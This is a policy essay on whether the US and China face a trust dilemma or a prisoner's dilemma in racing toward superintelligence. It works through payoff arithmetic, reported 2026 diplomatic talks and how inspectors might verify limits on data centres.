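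### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma?

Even a terrible race could be unavoidable if each country did better by racing whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman deny that the two countries are in this position. The table compares the payoffs in their example with those in a version where a country gains much more by racing alone.

| What the countries do | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
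|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each | 10 each |
| One races alone | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 12 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Its payoff is 12 instead of 10 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 10 each.

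In a trust dilemma, a country that expects its rival to hold back also wants to hold back, because that gives it 10 and racing gives it 2. It races only if it expects its rival to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, so the countries need confidence in each other more than they need punishments.

A country may not need much confidence that its rival will hold back to justify holding back itself. For example, holding back might be worth 10 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 2 and 1 in the same cases. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman point out that the more dangerous a race is, the less trust the countries need to hold back.

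That low threshold depends on the assumption that a race between the two countries is almost as bad as losing to the other. If each country got 5 when both raced and 6 when it raced alone, then to hold back itself, it would need to be 56% sure that the other would too. The situation would still be a trust dilemma, but much harder to solve.

The payoff for racing alone matters even more. Katzke and Futerman set it at 2 because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control and the collapse of its own democracy. Someone who thinks engineers can control superintelligence would set it far higher, turning the game into a prisoner's dilemma. So the trust dilemma depends on more than the belief that superintelligence would be a decisive weapon. The dangers must also be severe, and both governments must know it.

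One government that disagrees is enough to start a race. If America thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will race, and China will then race too, even if it would have preferred to hold back. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told leaders at a Pacific summit in November 2026 that superintelligence was "almost completely good". Someone who believes that has little reason to assign winning alone a payoff of only 2.

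### Should near-equals race less?

After DeepSeek released R1, many Americans concluded that the country had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib thought a close race was a reason to do the opposite. They imagined a 10-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts 9.5 miles ahead should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race, because each has a real chance of being shot.

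Critics might object that each increase in a country's AI lead is worth more than the last. Goldstein and Salib accept that this could be true if AI speeds up its own development. In their hypothetical example, a 5% advantage in AI is worth an extra 5% of the world economy, and a 10% advantage is worth an extra 20%. A country should then race harder the further ahead it is. But two countries that are level gain least from their first steps, and each can cancel out the other's gains by matching its spending.

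Armstrong and colleagues found that close races are the most dangerous. This is compatible with Goldstein and Salib's claim, because Armstrong and colleagues model what rivals do when they can't make an agreement, while Goldstein and Salib describe what rivals should want if they can. A rival that stops alone is still exposed to the danger if the other keeps racing.

Goldstein and Salib's argument helps critics of racing less if America is well ahead, because the country that is behind would most want to cancel the race. If AI is starting to speed up its own development, a country seven months ahead has a reason to race harder.

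That seems to contradict the two-country model, in which the country that is behind is less willing to pause. But cancelling the footrace removes the prize, so the slower runner no longer faces defeat, while a pause in AI development leaves the leader likely to win when development resumes. China would therefore have more reason to accept a deal that shared the benefits of AI than one that preserved an American lead.

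Goldstein and Salib suggest that America and China create a joint laboratory with two chief executives, one from each country, and share its profits and control equally. Both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would need to fear a sudden attack.

The laboratory would have to stay ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, or each country would suspect the other of having something better. It could therefore remove the rivalry between governments without slowing anyone down. It would also reverse the American policy of restricting China's access to advanced chips.

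### Would China race?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. At least in public, China does not obviously talk or behave as if it wants to get there first. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

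Xi's speeches fit this picture. The Daily Jagran reported that in July 2026 he praised open-source AI and said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". However, a country that is behind gains from sharing, so his position could be tactical. There is also evidence of military ambition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its adversaries.

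The American government also doubts some of China's abilities. Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the same interview, he said China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right about the chips, a few months of American caution are unlikely to put China in front.

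The case for racing can hold even if China does not race, because a China that carried on at its own pace might still build superintelligence first if America stopped for several years. But it would be much less likely to do so during the short American slowdown that Amodei and others have proposed.

The two governments have started to talk about the risks. In September 2026, besides the alert channel, they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

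Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, but the two sides had still not settled the details of the alert channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump told reporters that at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing, but when they asked what these would be, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Trump also told the summit that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

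The next day Bessent announced what he considered a major achievement of the trip, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at a summit in Miami.

These talks are weak evidence that either country would slow down. Neither government has offered to limit what its companies build, and the agreement on military decisions covers how armies use AI, not how fast laboratories improve it. Xi risks little by asking for cooperation, since limits on the most advanced models would hold back America first. Still, China keeps asking for talks about the risks, so it is not clear that it would race whatever America did. Washington could find out by proposing a specific limit that applied to both countries.

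### What could inspectors detect?

Inspections need to be better when a country has more to gain by cheating. In a trust dilemma, a country that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing in secret, so inspections only have to reassure each country that its rival is holding back.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that cheats undetected gets 12 instead of 10. Suppose that if inspectors catch it, both countries race and each gets 1. Cheating is then worse on average than complying if the chance of being caught is above about 18%. If racing alone were worth 50, because the winner expected to dominate the world, that threshold would rise to about 82%. People who think victory would be more valuable should therefore demand better inspections.

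Katzke and Futerman expect that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, adds that intelligence agencies could watch energy use and the movements of leading researchers. Outside auditors could check how companies use their computing power, and mechanisms built into chips could help enforce limits.

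Arms control often fails for a different reason. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that inspections must reveal enough to prove that a country is complying without exposing its military secrets. In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that inspections are easier when a technology's military and civilian forms look different, and when the country's economy does not depend on that technology.

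Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general fails both tests, but think superintelligence would pass, since nobody relies on it yet and its data centres would be easy to identify. Their argument was more convincing in 2024. The companies now closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public and build large data centres to serve customers as well as to do research. An inspector who could tell the two uses apart would probably also see commercial secrets.

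The methods could also stop working. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that hiding a project would be easier if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that improved algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement that relies on counting data centres could therefore buy time, but it probably wouldn't provide safety permanently.

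For now, satellites could help check a limit on the size of data centres. To check the speed limit that Amodei wants, inspectors would have to work inside the laboratories, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, and both countries would have to trust them.

The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions would be even harder to verify. An outside observer may see that a missile was launched, but not whether an officer chose the target or merely approved a machine's choice.
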